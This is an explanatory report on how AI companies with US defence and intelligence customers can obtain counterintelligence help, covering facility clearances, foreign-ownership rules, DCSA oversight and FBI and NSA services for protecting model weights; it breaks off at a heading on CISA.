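# Counterintelligence help for AI companies with government and military customers

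## Counterintelligence, classified information and the AI companies that hold it

Counterintelligence is the work of finding, stopping or misleading foreign intelligence services that try to steal secrets, recruit people or carry out sabotage. During the Cold War, American counterintelligence mostly protected secrets that the government owned, whether they were held in government laboratories or by weapons contractors. Companies that build large AI models now supply the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and foreign services have good reason to want what these companies have, but the government neither owns nor guards most of it.

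*Executive Order 12333* (1981, amended 2008), which sets out what each US intelligence agency may do, defines counterintelligence broadly. The definition covers any activity to "identify, deceive, exploit, disrupt, or protect against" spying and sabotage on behalf of foreign powers, as well as gathering information for that purpose.

Cybersecurity overlaps with counterintelligence but is a different job. A security team patches a flaw in a server no matter who might use it, while counterintelligence staff start by working out which intelligence service wants the company's secrets, what it already knows and whom it is likely to approach. Some of the methods an adversary might use don't involve a computer network, and a firewall would do little to stop them. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room at the company's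 San Francisco offices. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, the device was in a USB port behind a television, wrapped in toilet paper, and staff used the room to discuss the company's dealings with government, among other things. This is an allegation, and officials have not said that a foreign state was behind it.

Law enforcement and counterintelligence have different aims. Prosecutors want a conviction, so they need evidence they can show in open court. A counterintelligence officer may prefer no trial, because a spy who doesn't know he has been spotted can lead the officer to his handlers or carry false information home. The FBI does both kinds of work. Convictions also tend to come after the secrets have been taken. In January 2026 a jury convicted Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft.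 David Feith told the House Intelligence Committee that September, in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, that Ding had been secretly setting up a company in China and took more than 2,000 pages of Google's confidential AI material.

### The agencies

Five US agencies come up again and again in this field:

- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates spying inside the United States, and its director coordinates the counterintelligence work of all the agencies there.
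- The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) vets people for security clearances and oversees most of the companies that do classified work.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive computer systems; its AI Security Center works with industry on the security of AI.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and the private operators of things like power and water systems to defend their networks.
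- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the intelligence agencies, and its National Counterintelligence and Security Center writes the national counterintelligence strategy and does outreach to companies and universities.

The Central Intelligence Agency is missing from the list because the executive order bars it from internal security work in the United States. The order also limits the Defense Department's own counterintelligence activity to supporting its components, which do not include private software companies. The FBI is therefore the natural first call for an AI firm with no defence contract. But the order directs agencies to share intelligence with private firms only "as appropriate", and it gives companies no right they could enforce in court.

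### Three kinds of information

Classified information is government information that only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see. Officials grade it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to the damage they would expect from its disclosure. An AI company's engineers may see it when they work inside a military or intelligence network, either in the documents that users give the model or in a fault report that reveals what an operation is about. The company itself then needs a facility clearance, which is the government's decision that a firm may have such access.

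A much larger volume of government material is controlled unclassified information, which is not classified but must by rule be protected. Military staff produce it constantly in planning, supply and administration, and they now work on it with commercial chatbots. The Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work, in December 2025. At the end of August 2026 it added a military version of ChatGPT alongside Google's Gemini, and the platform had by then drawn more than 1.7 million users, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026).

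AI companies also have secrets of their own. The most valuable are model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Training methods, unreleased research and product plans matter too. Hardly any of this is classified, because the US government can generally classify only information that it owns, controls or has had someone produce for it, such as a stealth coating that the Air Force paid for. The well-known exception is nuclear weapons data, which the law treats as secret wherever it arises. The weights of a commercial model are legally a trade secret, even if a foreign military would value them. The company decides who may see them, and the courts mostly get involved after someone has taken them.

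### The customers, and how a model reaches them

On 1 May 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Its release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, refers to "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Impact levels are the department's scale for how sensitive the data in a computing environment may be. Level 5 covers controlled unclassified information. Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

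The eight companies are in different businesses. SpaceX is included because it now owns xAI, the maker of the Grok models. NVIDIA is best known for chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle rent out computing power that runs other firms' models as well as their own. Reflection is a startup that NVIDIA backs. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already on contract while others were still settling details. The department gave no dates or prices. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released "no meaningful information" about contractual safeguards against misuse. The public therefore knows little about what each firm will do on the classified networks.

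Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was notably absent. Claude had already been running on classified networks inside Maven, a toolkit from the data company Palantir, but Anthropic had fallen out with the administration over safety restrictions on military use. By September, the Defense Department was fast-tracking a migration to other models, according to Brandi Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's then-unreleased Mythos model even while the administration tried to ban the firm from government work. Losing a contract probably does not make a company much less interesting to a foreign intelligence service, because the company still has the model weights and employees who remember how the military used the models.

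The Department of Energy, whose laboratories look after the nuclear stockpile, is also a customer. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. Jacob Wentz's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, published by CSIS, warns that although the classified weapons systems sit on closed networks, much of the AI work around them happens in less restricted places. It adds that a thief who wanted only commercial AI secrets there could also obtain information closely related to the nuclear programme.

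A model bound for any of these networks normally starts as a commercial product, which the company trains for the general market on its own or rented machines. Once there is an agreement, engineers install a copy in a computing environment that the department has approved for the relevant impact level. A cloud company may run that environment, or the model may arrive as a component of another contractor's product, as Claude did. Patrick Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the military's ChatGPT went through months of security testing before it could handle even unclassified work. A former defence official said that such testing involves the NSA and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks. OpenAI has said that data on GenAI.mil stays inside the government environment and is not used to train its commercial models.

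After a model is delivered, the government secures the copy on its classified network, which only people with clearances can reach, while the company keeps the original on commercial infrastructure, where staff without clearances work on it every day. A foreign intelligence service that wants the weights will presumably target the commercial copy. This is less likely for a version tuned on classified material, which would presumably have to stay on the government side. The Pentagon also wants openly released models, which anyone can download, so only the military's use of them is left to protect.

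### Why these firms are not like older defence contractors

The government is an aircraft manufacturer's main customer for a fighter. It pays for the design, decides which parts of it are secret and inspects the plant. Wentz points out that microprocessors, the internet and nuclear weapons were developed largely under defence programmes, whereas private firms built the most capable AI for commercial reasons.

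AI companies face a different security problem from makers of fighter jets, partly because they sell their product to the public. A foreign laboratory can open thousands of chatbot accounts and use the answers to train its own model. This is called distillation, and it copies a model's abilities without access to its weights. In April 2026 the White House said that foreign entities, mainly in China, were doing this on an industrial scale through tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

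Security clearances, the government's usual way of checking people, do not cover most of the people who matter at AI companies. The leading companies grew from hundreds of employees to thousands within a few years, and they recruit researchers worldwide, many of whom are not American citizens. US rules reserve clearances for citizens, with narrow exceptions, although foreign nationality is a poor guide to who is a spy. An AI company therefore cannot require clearances for access to its most valuable asset, as a weapons plant does, without losing many of the people who make that asset. Instead, it tends to have a small group cleared for government work inside a much larger company without clearances.

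Feith adds that lab employees travel, change jobs, publish research and work with outside contractors and cloud providers. He thinks this openness drives American innovation but also leaves a great deal exposed. He later proposed a graduated partnership between government and such firms.

Under the older system, walls and clearances did not always keep secrets safe. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its tight secrecy, and US officials have concluded more than once that China stole data on military aircraft. But the government knew which of the older contractors' secrets mattered and assigned people to watch over them. It is not yet clear that the government does either for the AI companies.

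### The July 2026 hearing

On 21 July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee held an open hearing as part of its review of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations. Rick Crawford, the chairman, said in the committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026) that China and Russia had taken advantage of American "counterintelligence vulnerabilities", and called for stronger partnerships with private companies. The witnesses went further on AI, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that anyone at China's Ministry of State Security today would be "looking at frontier model companies", those that build the most capable AI. H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said that "the counterintelligence threat has lagged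 way behind", evidently meaning the response to the threat. He attributed this to the long focus on terrorism after 2001, which drew resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies and researchers inside American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, agreed that the targets now include private companies.

These are the judgements of former officials, not measurements. Some of the witnesses also had wider concerns. In his written testimony in *25 Years After 9/11*, Seth Jones writes mostly about missiles, drones and sabotage, though he also describes Chinese cyber campaigns against US companies and calls the intelligence effort siloed and under-resourced. Still, officials from the Bush, Trump and Biden administrations agreed here, which they do not often do.

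In September 2025, Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* reported that the ODNI was considering cuts to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which works with companies on counterintelligence. Under NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security, the White House has since offered to work with AI firms that want help protecting their technology. But as of the July hearing, it had set up no counterintelligence framework for AI equivalent to the one for quantum computing, where recent executive orders task the FBI and the intelligence agencies with protecting research from foreign spies.

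## Getting cleared to hold classified information

The US government already runs a counterintelligence service for private companies, but a company mostly has to do classified work to benefit from it. The service is part of the National Industrial Security Program, which dates from 1993 and replaced separate schemes at various federal agencies. DCSA administers it for the Defense Department and 35 other agencies. According to *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), DCSA covers an estimated 90 to 95% of US classified contracts and oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities.

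The requirements for companies are in 32 CFR Part 117. Security officers usually call this rule the NISPOM, after the programme's operating manual, and its current text is online in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). The rule refers to a "cognizant security agency" because a few departments, such as Energy, can oversee their own contractors. For a company that sells AI to the armed forces, in practice that agency is DCSA.

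### Finding a sponsor

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government customer or a company that already has a clearance must sponsor it, and there must be a legitimate government need for it to see classified information. If bidders have to see classified material to compete for a contract, the sponsor can act during bidding, so a startup doesn't have to win the contract first.

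An AI company's sponsor may well be another company. If a model reaches the military as a component of a larger contractor's product, as Claude did through Palantir, that contractor can ask DCSA to start the clearance process. The eCFR text on subcontracting requires the request to state the level of clearance and justify it in full. If the clearance comes too late for the contract, DCSA will continue the process as long as the AI company cooperated and has a reasonable chance of classified work within the next year or so.

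The company must also exist under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of honest dealing. A company whose staff will never see classified information does not qualify, however sensitive its technology. Many AI sales therefore do not qualify a company for a clearance. For example, sales of unclassified chatbots for military staff are instead covered by contract terms on controlled unclassified information.

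DCSA decides separately whether a company may keep classified material on its own premises. A firm whose engineers do all their classified work at a military base or another contractor's site can have a facility clearance without a secure room of its own. Officials call this "access elsewhere", and it suits AI companies fairly well because the customer or a cloud provider often runs the classified environment.

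The process can be slow. DCSA can, at its discretion, grant an interim clearance before it finishes its investigations. In Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, Mark Nehmer, who works on analytics at DCSA, expected some 43,000 clearance requests a year now that Congress has encouraged the Pentagon to buy more commercial products. He hoped to cut parts of the vetting, but not the whole process, from months to hours.

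### Who needs a clearance

eCFR's *Procedures* requires a cleared company to appoint a senior management official, who answers for the whole facility and cannot delegate that responsibility. In a startup this is usually the chief executive. The company also needs a facility security officer, who directs the protection of classified information, and an insider threat official. All of them must be US citizens with clearances at the level of the company's own, but in a small firm one person can do more than one of these jobs.

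Other people with power over the company, such as directors and majority shareholders, go on a list of key managers. DCSA can require them to get clearances or let the board exclude them from classified information. To exclude someone, the board has to declare that the person will not have access and is not in a position to harm the company's performance of classified contracts. This can help a lab with a foreign citizen among its founders, but the board might find it awkward to make that declaration about a chief scientist who decides how the company trains the model the military is buying.

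Some companies may prefer to put their government business in a subsidiary. DCSA treats the parent and subsidiary separately, and decides whether the parent needs a clearance too. If the parent does, its clearance has to be at least as high as the subsidiary's.

Ordinary employees need a clearance only if their work on the contract requires one. Before they see anything classified, they must also have a need to know the particular information and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under the eCFR text, contractors must keep clearance requests to the minimum and not build up a "cache" of cleared employees, so a company can't clear its whole research staff as a precaution against spies.

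Foreign citizens can see classified information only under a limited access authorisation. DCSA grants these rarely, when a specific contract urgently needs someone's unusual skills and no suitable American is readily available. Holders still cannot see Top Secret or intelligence information, among other categories. Hiring a highly skilled foreign researcher and seeking an authorisation later is therefore a poor plan for a company that wants to work with intelligence agencies.

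### Foreign investors

Before granting a clearance, DCSA examines whether the company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A foreign investor, lender or customer could use its position to get access to classified information or disrupt a classified contract. Under the test in DCSA's *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence*, a foreign interest's power over the company counts "whether or not exercised", so an investor can be a problem even if it has never interfered.

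The company answers questions about its foreign ties on a form, the SF 328. If any answer is yes, DCSA weighs the source and size of the foreign interest, any record of espionage against the United States, and the sensitivity of the information the company would see, among other factors. Foreign debt, contracts and income can count as well as ownership, so an AI company with a large overseas customer may have to explain that tie even if all its shareholders are American. To address ties other than ownership, DCSA may accept changes to a loan or contract, a reduction in foreign income, or physical separation of the unit that does the classified work.

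Where the problem is ownership, the remedy depends mainly on how much control the investor has:

| Foreign investor's position | Usual remedy | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, but no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board names the shareholder, certifies that it will have no access, and confirms this every year |
| Right to a board seat, but no control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen joins as an outside director; there are no limits on the company's access |
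| Effective ownership or control | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a minority voice on the board; access to Top Secret and certain other categories may require a government finding that it is consistent with national security |
| Effective ownership or control, where the owner gives up its votes | Voting trust or proxy agreement | Cleared US citizens with no earlier ties to the company vote the foreign shares; there are no limits on the company's access |

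Under this scheme, if a sovereign wealth fund owns a few per cent of an AI company and has no right to a board seat, the company might need only a board resolution. If the fund has a seat, the company would probably need a security control agreement, which is more of a burden. It requires a permanent board committee on government security, a plan to keep foreign staff and visitors from information they aren't allowed to see, and a plan to keep the company's electronic communications separate from the investor's. DCSA meets the committee at least once a year. Special security agreements, voting trusts and proxy agreements involve the same arrangements.

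A cleared company must report material changes in its foreign ties and notify DCSA in writing as soon as it enters talks that could reasonably lead to foreign control. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, an interagency body chaired by the Treasury, may review the same deal in parallel, on a different timetable. If DCSA cannot agree on a remedy with the parties, it can recommend that the committee open a full investigation.

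Companies without clearances may soon go through some of this too. Joyce (2025), in *DCSA Director*, reports that DCSA will extend its assessments of foreign ownership, control or influence to all Defense Department contracts worth more than $5 million. An AI company could easily have a contract of that size for unclassified work.

### Computers and insiders

A contractor may not process classified information on a computer system until DCSA has authorised that system. The company first assesses how much damage a breach could do, then selects and installs security controls to match, tests them and certifies the results to DCSA. It has to appoint a trained manager for the system, monitor what users do on it, and inspect it at least once a year. A change that affects security may require a new authorisation. AI companies release new models every few months, so this could be a burden for a firm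 that hosts its own classified system. If a firm's model runs in a customer's or cloud provider's environment, that customer or provider handles most of the paperwork.

Intelligence material and the most closely held military programmes come with requirements beyond the baseline, which apply through the particular contract, according to eCFR's *Supplement to this rule*. The agency responsible for the information also decides who may see it, so a Top Secret clearance may not be enough for work on an intelligence network.

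Every cleared company also needs an insider threat programme to gather and report signs that someone may be misusing access. The company must train cleared employees before they first see classified information and every year after, including on how foreign intelligence services recruit people. The training requirement does not cover staff without clearances.

### Reviews and penalties

Defense Department guidance calls for a security review every 12 months at sites that hold classified material or operate under a foreign ownership agreement, and every 18 months elsewhere. DCSA can schedule a review earlier or later depending on risk. One representative can review a small site with no classified storage in a day, while large sites take longer. Specialists review any classified computers. DCSA normally gives notice but can arrive unannounced. Companies also inspect themselves at least once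 a year, and the senior management official certifies to DCSA that the company has completed the inspection and fixed any problems it found.

If a company does not meet the requirements, DCSA can invalidate its clearance. The company then cannot bid for new classified contracts, but it can continue existing ones if the customer agrees, and it has a chance to fix the problems. If a company is unable or unwilling to protect classified information, DCSA can revoke its clearance, and the company must return or dispose of all its classified material.

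### What a cleared company must report

Most of the information DCSA works from comes from companies, so the reporting duties in eCFR's *Reporting requirements* matter a good deal for counterintelligence. A cleared company must send DCSA a suspicious contact report about any attempt to get unauthorised access to classified information or to its cleared facility, and about any contact which suggests that a foreign service may be targeting a cleared employee. It must also report adverse information about cleared employees, such as signs that somebody may no longer be trustworthy, but not rumour. US courts have held that a contractor may not be liable for defamation when it makes a report the government requires.

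A cleared company must promptly report actual, probable or possible espionage in writing to the nearest FBI field office and send a copy to DCSA. This duty covers "any of its locations", which makes it wider than the duty to report suspicious contacts. A hidden recorder in an office where nobody does classified work would seem to fall within it. An odd message from a recruiter to an uncleared researcher is a less clear case of "possible" espionage, but a cautious company would probably report it anyway.

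If classified information is lost or may have leaked, the company starts an inquiry immediately. It sends DCSA an initial report once it has confirmed the problem, then a final report that identifies whoever was responsible. Cleared defence contractors must report cyber incidents on classified systems immediately. For intrusions into unclassified networks, the reporting duty depends on the contract. After an incident, Pentagon staff can ask to examine the company's equipment, but the company only has to give them the access they need to establish whether anyone stole Defense Department information. The theft of a commercial model's weights from an ordinary company network could well fall outside these cyber provisions, but the company would still have to tell the FBI about espionage.

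### The help that comes with a clearance

In return, the company gets regular contact with people whose job includes counterintelligence. DCSA has counterintelligence special agents in its four regions, alongside the industrial security representatives who review companies and receive their suspicious contact reports. The representatives also give informal advice between reviews. One DCSA employee told GAO that they called each of their larger and more complex companies at least once a month, and another said that most of their visits to industry were not for formal reviews.

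DCSA must give a new facility security officer an initial briefing, and it provides training and threat awareness material that companies can use for their own staff. Under the rule, the senior management official is also expected to base decisions on classified threat reporting. Access to that reporting may be the most valuable part of the arrangement for the head of an AI company, because an uncleared executive generally cannot see it. But the rule does not guarantee a briefing on who is targeting the company, and the reporting section does not require DCSA to tell a company what happened to its reports.

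DCSA follows up on suspicious contact reports. Its older leaflet *Reporting the Threat* calls reports from industry the agency's "primary tool" for spotting attempts to collect protected information. In August 2025 David Cattler, then DCSA's director, said that the agency had received more than 32,000 suspicious contact reports "last year" and considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious, according to Joyce. In Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*, another official gave figures of 30,000 contacts a year and 4,000 or 5,000 "credible reports of enemy activity", and said that DCSA works closely with the FBI to facilitate arrests.

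DCSA takes between a tenth and a sixth of the reports seriously. Neither figure is the share proven to involve espionage, and the two officials may have used different definitions or years.

DCSA also publishes an annual report on the methods that foreign collectors use against cleared companies. In the 2025 edition, released in January 2026, the most common method was sending in a résumé, which accounted for 28% of reported attempts (DCSA, 2026). Approaches to experts, such as offers of paid consulting, made up 21%, and the abuse of business relationships 16%. DCSA described this as a significant shift towards human approaches and away from purely technical attacks. Email was the channel in 32% of incidents, and 43% of incidents came from East Asia and the Pacific.

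The edition before that came out in November 2024. In its preface, quoted in DCSA's *Now available* (2024), Cattler called the threat "complex, interconnected, and coordinated". The 2023 edition, which GAO cites, listed electronics, software, and military command and communications systems as the main targets. Software is also near the top of the 2025 list, behind aeronautic systems.

Applying the 28% to Cattler's 32,000 reports would be a mistake, because DCSA gave no total with the percentages and Cattler's "last year" may not be the year that the 2025 edition covers. The reports also include only contacts that cleared companies noticed and thought suspicious, so they leave out hackers who left no trace and most approaches to AI researchers without clearances. Still, a leading AI lab gets a great many job applications, and its recruiters could use the finding about résumés with or without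 a clearance.

### A firm of 1,000 people

Suppose an AI company with 1,000 employees wins a contract to adapt its model for a Secret military network. Forty engineers and support staff will work on it, all inside the customer's computing environment. The customer sponsors the company for a facility clearance. The company has a foreign investor with a small stake and no right to a board seat, so DCSA accepts a board resolution to address the foreign investment.

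The 40 people on the project need Secret clearances. So do the chief executive, who is the senior management official, and a security specialist hired as both facility security officer and insider threat official, which brings the total to 42. If DCSA agrees, the board excludes the other directors from classified information. If six of the 40 are foreign citizens, the company will almost certainly have to replace them on the project.

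The other 958 employees are not cleared. They include nearly everyone who trained the model and, very likely, most of those who can access its weights. DCSA does not vet them, and the company doesn't have to report their foreign contacts as it would for the 42. The company decides how thoroughly to check them. If a stranger offers one of the 40 a lavish consulting fee to talk about the contract, the company must file a suspicious contact report. If the same stranger makes the same offer to an uncleared engineer who manages the servers where the weights are stored, the company has no such duty, although the FBI rule may apply.

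The original weights stay outside too, and the company cannot get round this by asking for a classification. eCFR's *Classification* requires a contractor that thinks its own work may need to be secret to protect it as if it were classified and send it to an interested agency for a decision. But the work must incorporate classified information that the contractor has already seen, and it must pass the usual test of government ownership or control. An ordinary commercial model meets neither requirement.

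If the 40 tune the military's copy of the model on secret documents, that copy would presumably become classified, and they would have to handle it accordingly. The company would still have the separate problem of protecting the original model.

A DCSA reviewer who visits this company will look at the records of the 42, their training, the insider threat programme and any security incidents, but has little reason to ask who can download the weights. A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal the weights, which are the company's main product, even if the company had received a perfect rating.

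### How well DCSA's oversight works

According to GAO, DCSA carried out 4,634 security reviews in fiscal year 2025 and documented 815 security violations, meaning incidents that could reasonably have led to the loss or compromise of classified information. Most were data spills, where classified information turns up on an unclassified system. Companies reported most of the violations themselves, and they had closed about 70% of all violations by September 2025, after an average of 67 days. DCSA was also tracking 1,032 open vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that someone could exploit. The largest categories were poor procedures and poor security training, and computer security ranked fifth.

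These figures don't measure how often foreign spies succeed. Companies can only report what they notice, and DCSA finds vulnerabilities mainly where it has done a review. HSToday's *GAO* reports that DCSA does less than 40% of the inspections it is supposed to make. DCSA estimated in 2023 that it had the resources to properly oversee only 25 to 30% of cleared industry. Its officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year a review is late.

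Money is part of the explanation. DCSA spent $163 million on industrial security in fiscal year 2025, up from $103 million two years earlier, but it spends well over $1 billion a year on vetting people. It had 479 industrial security staff. In 2023 DCSA proposed options for hiring more reviewers, the largest of which would have added over 400 people. By September 2025 the Pentagon office that oversees DCSA had adopted none of them, and officials there said the proposal lacked the data and policy basis to justify action.

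GAO's criticism of one DCSA office matters to AI companies. Since 2019 a national centre has overseen many of the "access elsewhere" firms, about 5,000, so that regional staff can concentrate on sites that hold classified material. The company in the example could easily be assigned to it. In June 2025 the centre had 11 government employees and 47 contractors. GAO held 12 focus groups with DCSA's regional staff, and all 12 criticised the centre. Participants complained that it sent companies slow or "cookie-cutter" replies and that firms came back from it in disarray. DCSA planned to increase the centre's remote reviews from 100 in fiscal year 2025 to between 800 and 1,200 in 2026, with eight people on loan from the regions. That should improve coverage, but participants in eight of the groups thought in-person visits were essential for finding problems.

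Participants in six groups also said that many insider threat programmes did not work well. Staff at one company with five employees described their programme to a reviewer by saying, "Well, we look at each other and that's it". That may well be enough for five people, but it won't work for a fast-growing AI company with hundreds of new staff. On this evidence, such a company shouldn't assume that its programme works just because it has the required documents.

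GAO found the database slow and often unavailable, and counterintelligence staff cannot move its data to classified systems, which makes company reports less useful to them. Industry representatives said that changes such as new ownership could take a year to approve, and that a company could submit only one change at a time. An AI firm that raises money twice a year might therefore never have an up-to-date record.

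GAO made four recommendations: better analytical tools for regional staff, a plan for the staff shortage, a proper assessment of the national centre, and consultation with users on the replacement database. The Defense Department agreed with all four but did not explain how it would carry out the last. Its plan for the shortage may not add staff. Officials told GAO they were considering less frequent reviews and a larger role for the military departments. DCSA is also running a pilot that would have contractors do more of the review work themselves.

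## Asking for help without a clearance

A company without a facility clearance can still ask US agencies for help, and a cleared company can do the same for the staff and networks that DCSA doesn't review. In the earlier example, those are the 958 employees without clearances and the servers that hold the original weights. The FBI will talk to any company. CISA mainly serves operators of critical infrastructure, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center mainly publishes advice. The NSA's technical services are probably the most useful. They require a defence contract but no clearance, so a company that sells the Pentagon only an unclassified chatbot can use them.

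### The FBI

The FBI can investigate spying at a company that has never worked for the government, because the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made it a federal crime to steal a trade secret for the benefit of a foreign state. Trade secrets can include model weights.

A company should contact its nearest FBI field office, ideally before anything has gone wrong. The office's private sector coordinator can put the company in touch with counterintelligence agents and arrange a briefing for executives or staff on how foreign intelligence services approach people. The FBI also has free training material, such as *The Nevernight Connection* (2020), a short film in which a foreign intelligence service uses a fake profile on a networking site to recruit a former US official.

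There are also two membership programmes. InfraGard is for individuals, so a lab's security manager would join rather than the lab itself. Applicants must be US citizens who work in critical infrastructure, and the FBI vets them before admitting them. The Domestic Security Alliance Council is for large companies, generally those with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, which take part through their heads of security. The biggest AI developers would qualify, but most startups would not. Members of either programme get unclassified reports and meet FBI staff and their counterparts at other companies.

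InfraGard is not a place to discuss anything sensitive. In December 2022, a hacker who had applied for membership in the name of a real chief executive got into the members' portal and offered the contact details of more than 80,000 members for sale.

The FBI does not guard a company's networks or screen its job applicants. It decides for itself whether to open an investigation, and it may tell the company very little about what it finds. Its general cyber advice is fairly basic. According to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, Operation Winter SHIELD, which the FBI launched in early 2026, is a set of ten recommended actions, such as stronger login protection and backups that a company can restore after an attack. A leading AI lab should already be doing all of this. In late November the White House said a follow-up was coming.

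Prosecutors have reorganised too. The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce Departments created in 2023 to fight technology theft, had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. The Trump administration later disbanded it, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force with members from the FBI and the department's National Security Division. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists six functions, which cover enforcement, coordination and legal policy. None is a service that a company can request, so the field office is still the place to start.

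Companies should also think about what they hand over. According to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, the New York Times reported on 4 December 2026 that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching networks used by the CIA and FBI. China denies it. This is not a good reason to avoid the FBI, but an agent looking into a suspicious recruiter doesn't need a diagram of the servers where the company keeps its model weights.

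### The NSA's services for defence contractors

The NSA offers free cybersecurity services to the "defense industrial base" (DIB), the companies that supply the armed forces. To qualify, a company must have an active Defense Department contract or access to non-public information from the department, according to the NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services*. Subcontractors are also eligible, so an AI company whose model reaches the military inside another firm's product should qualify even if it has never signed a contract with the Pentagon itself.

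There are four services, and a company can sign up for any or all of them:

- **Protective DNS.** DNS is the system that turns a website's name into a network address. When an employee clicks on a link in a fraudulent email, the computer first has to look up the address, and the NSA's filter blocks the lookup if the site is a known or suspected danger. The filter combines commercial data with the NSA's own, according to the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center in DC3's *DIB Support and Resources*.
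- **Attack surface management.** The NSA's team looks for everything the company has exposed to the internet, scans it for weaknesses and sends a report with the most urgent problems first. It ranks them partly by which flaws attackers are already exploiting.
- **Threat intelligence collaboration.** The NSA opens a secure channel to the company's own analysts, shares non-public information about attacks on defence contractors, and takes questions and feedback.
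- **Autonomous penetration testing.** An AI-powered platform attacks the company's internal network to find out how far an intruder could get. It can also imitate a malicious insider, with or without a password. The NSA describes this as a service for small businesses, so a large lab may not get it and probably has better testers of its own.

These services would not stop every theft of model weights. A DNS filter won't stop an engineer from copying files to a portable drive, and it probably won't catch a thief who uploads them to a cloud storage service that the company also uses. Attack surface management could find a forgotten server open to the internet, which is a realistic way in, but it won't find an employee who has agreed to work for a foreign service. For a company with a strong security team, the threat intelligence is probably the most valuable service, because some of it comes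 from the NSA's interception of foreign communications and no commercial supplier can sell it.

To enrol, a company emails the NSA or fills in a web form. On the NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services Contact Form*, the company states whether it has access to Defense Department information and whether it has an active contract. If it has a contract, it also gives the contract number, the part of the department concerned, and its CAGE code, an identifier for government suppliers. Staff confirm that the company qualifies, the company signs a short form, and commercial providers help to set up the services. The NSA says this can take less than 30 minutes. The Defense Department pays for the services.

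Companies that enrol don't have to report incidents to the NSA centre that runs the services, though any reporting duties in their defence contracts still apply. Before enrolling, a company should ask what the commercial providers record and what they pass on to the government.

Eligibility depends on the company, not on a particular network. But the Defense Department pays for the services to protect its own information and the contractor's intellectual property. An AI company that mostly wants to protect the commercial network where it trains its models should therefore ask at the start whether the services will cover that network.

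A company in Anthropic's position would no longer be eligible if it lost all its defence work and its access to department information.

The future of these services came into doubt in September 2026, when the NSA began to reorganise itself into five "mission centers", one of them for AI. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reported that it was unclear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which runs the contractor services. The NSA's leaders had allowed 30 days for the change and, according to a current and a former official, knew that it would "break things". However, the NSA (2026) was still directing contractors to the free services in a press release of 20 October.

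### The AI Security Center

The NSA now calls its AI Security Center the Super Intelligence Security Center. In late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The order did not change what the term covers, so the center appears to be the same organisation.

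When the NSA announced the centre in 2023, its director at the time, General Paul Nakasone, promised that it would "help industry understand the threats against their intellectual property", according to MeriTalk's *NSA Launching New AI Security Center*. That is close to what an AI company would want from a counterintelligence service. But the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* gives a narrower mission, which is to promote the secure use of AI in national security systems and among defence contractors. The NSA's definition of AI security includes protection against theft, and the agency wants to "advance partnerships with industry", but it describes the centre's aims and expertise without listing services and their entry requirements.

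So far the centre's clearest benefit to the average AI company is its guidance. In April 2024 it published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which anyone can download, with partner agencies in the United States and abroad. Its recommendations include keeping model weights in a tightly restricted, separate part of the network. A company that wants more specific help, such as advice on its own plans for storing weights, has to ask the centre, which decides what help to give.

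### CISA

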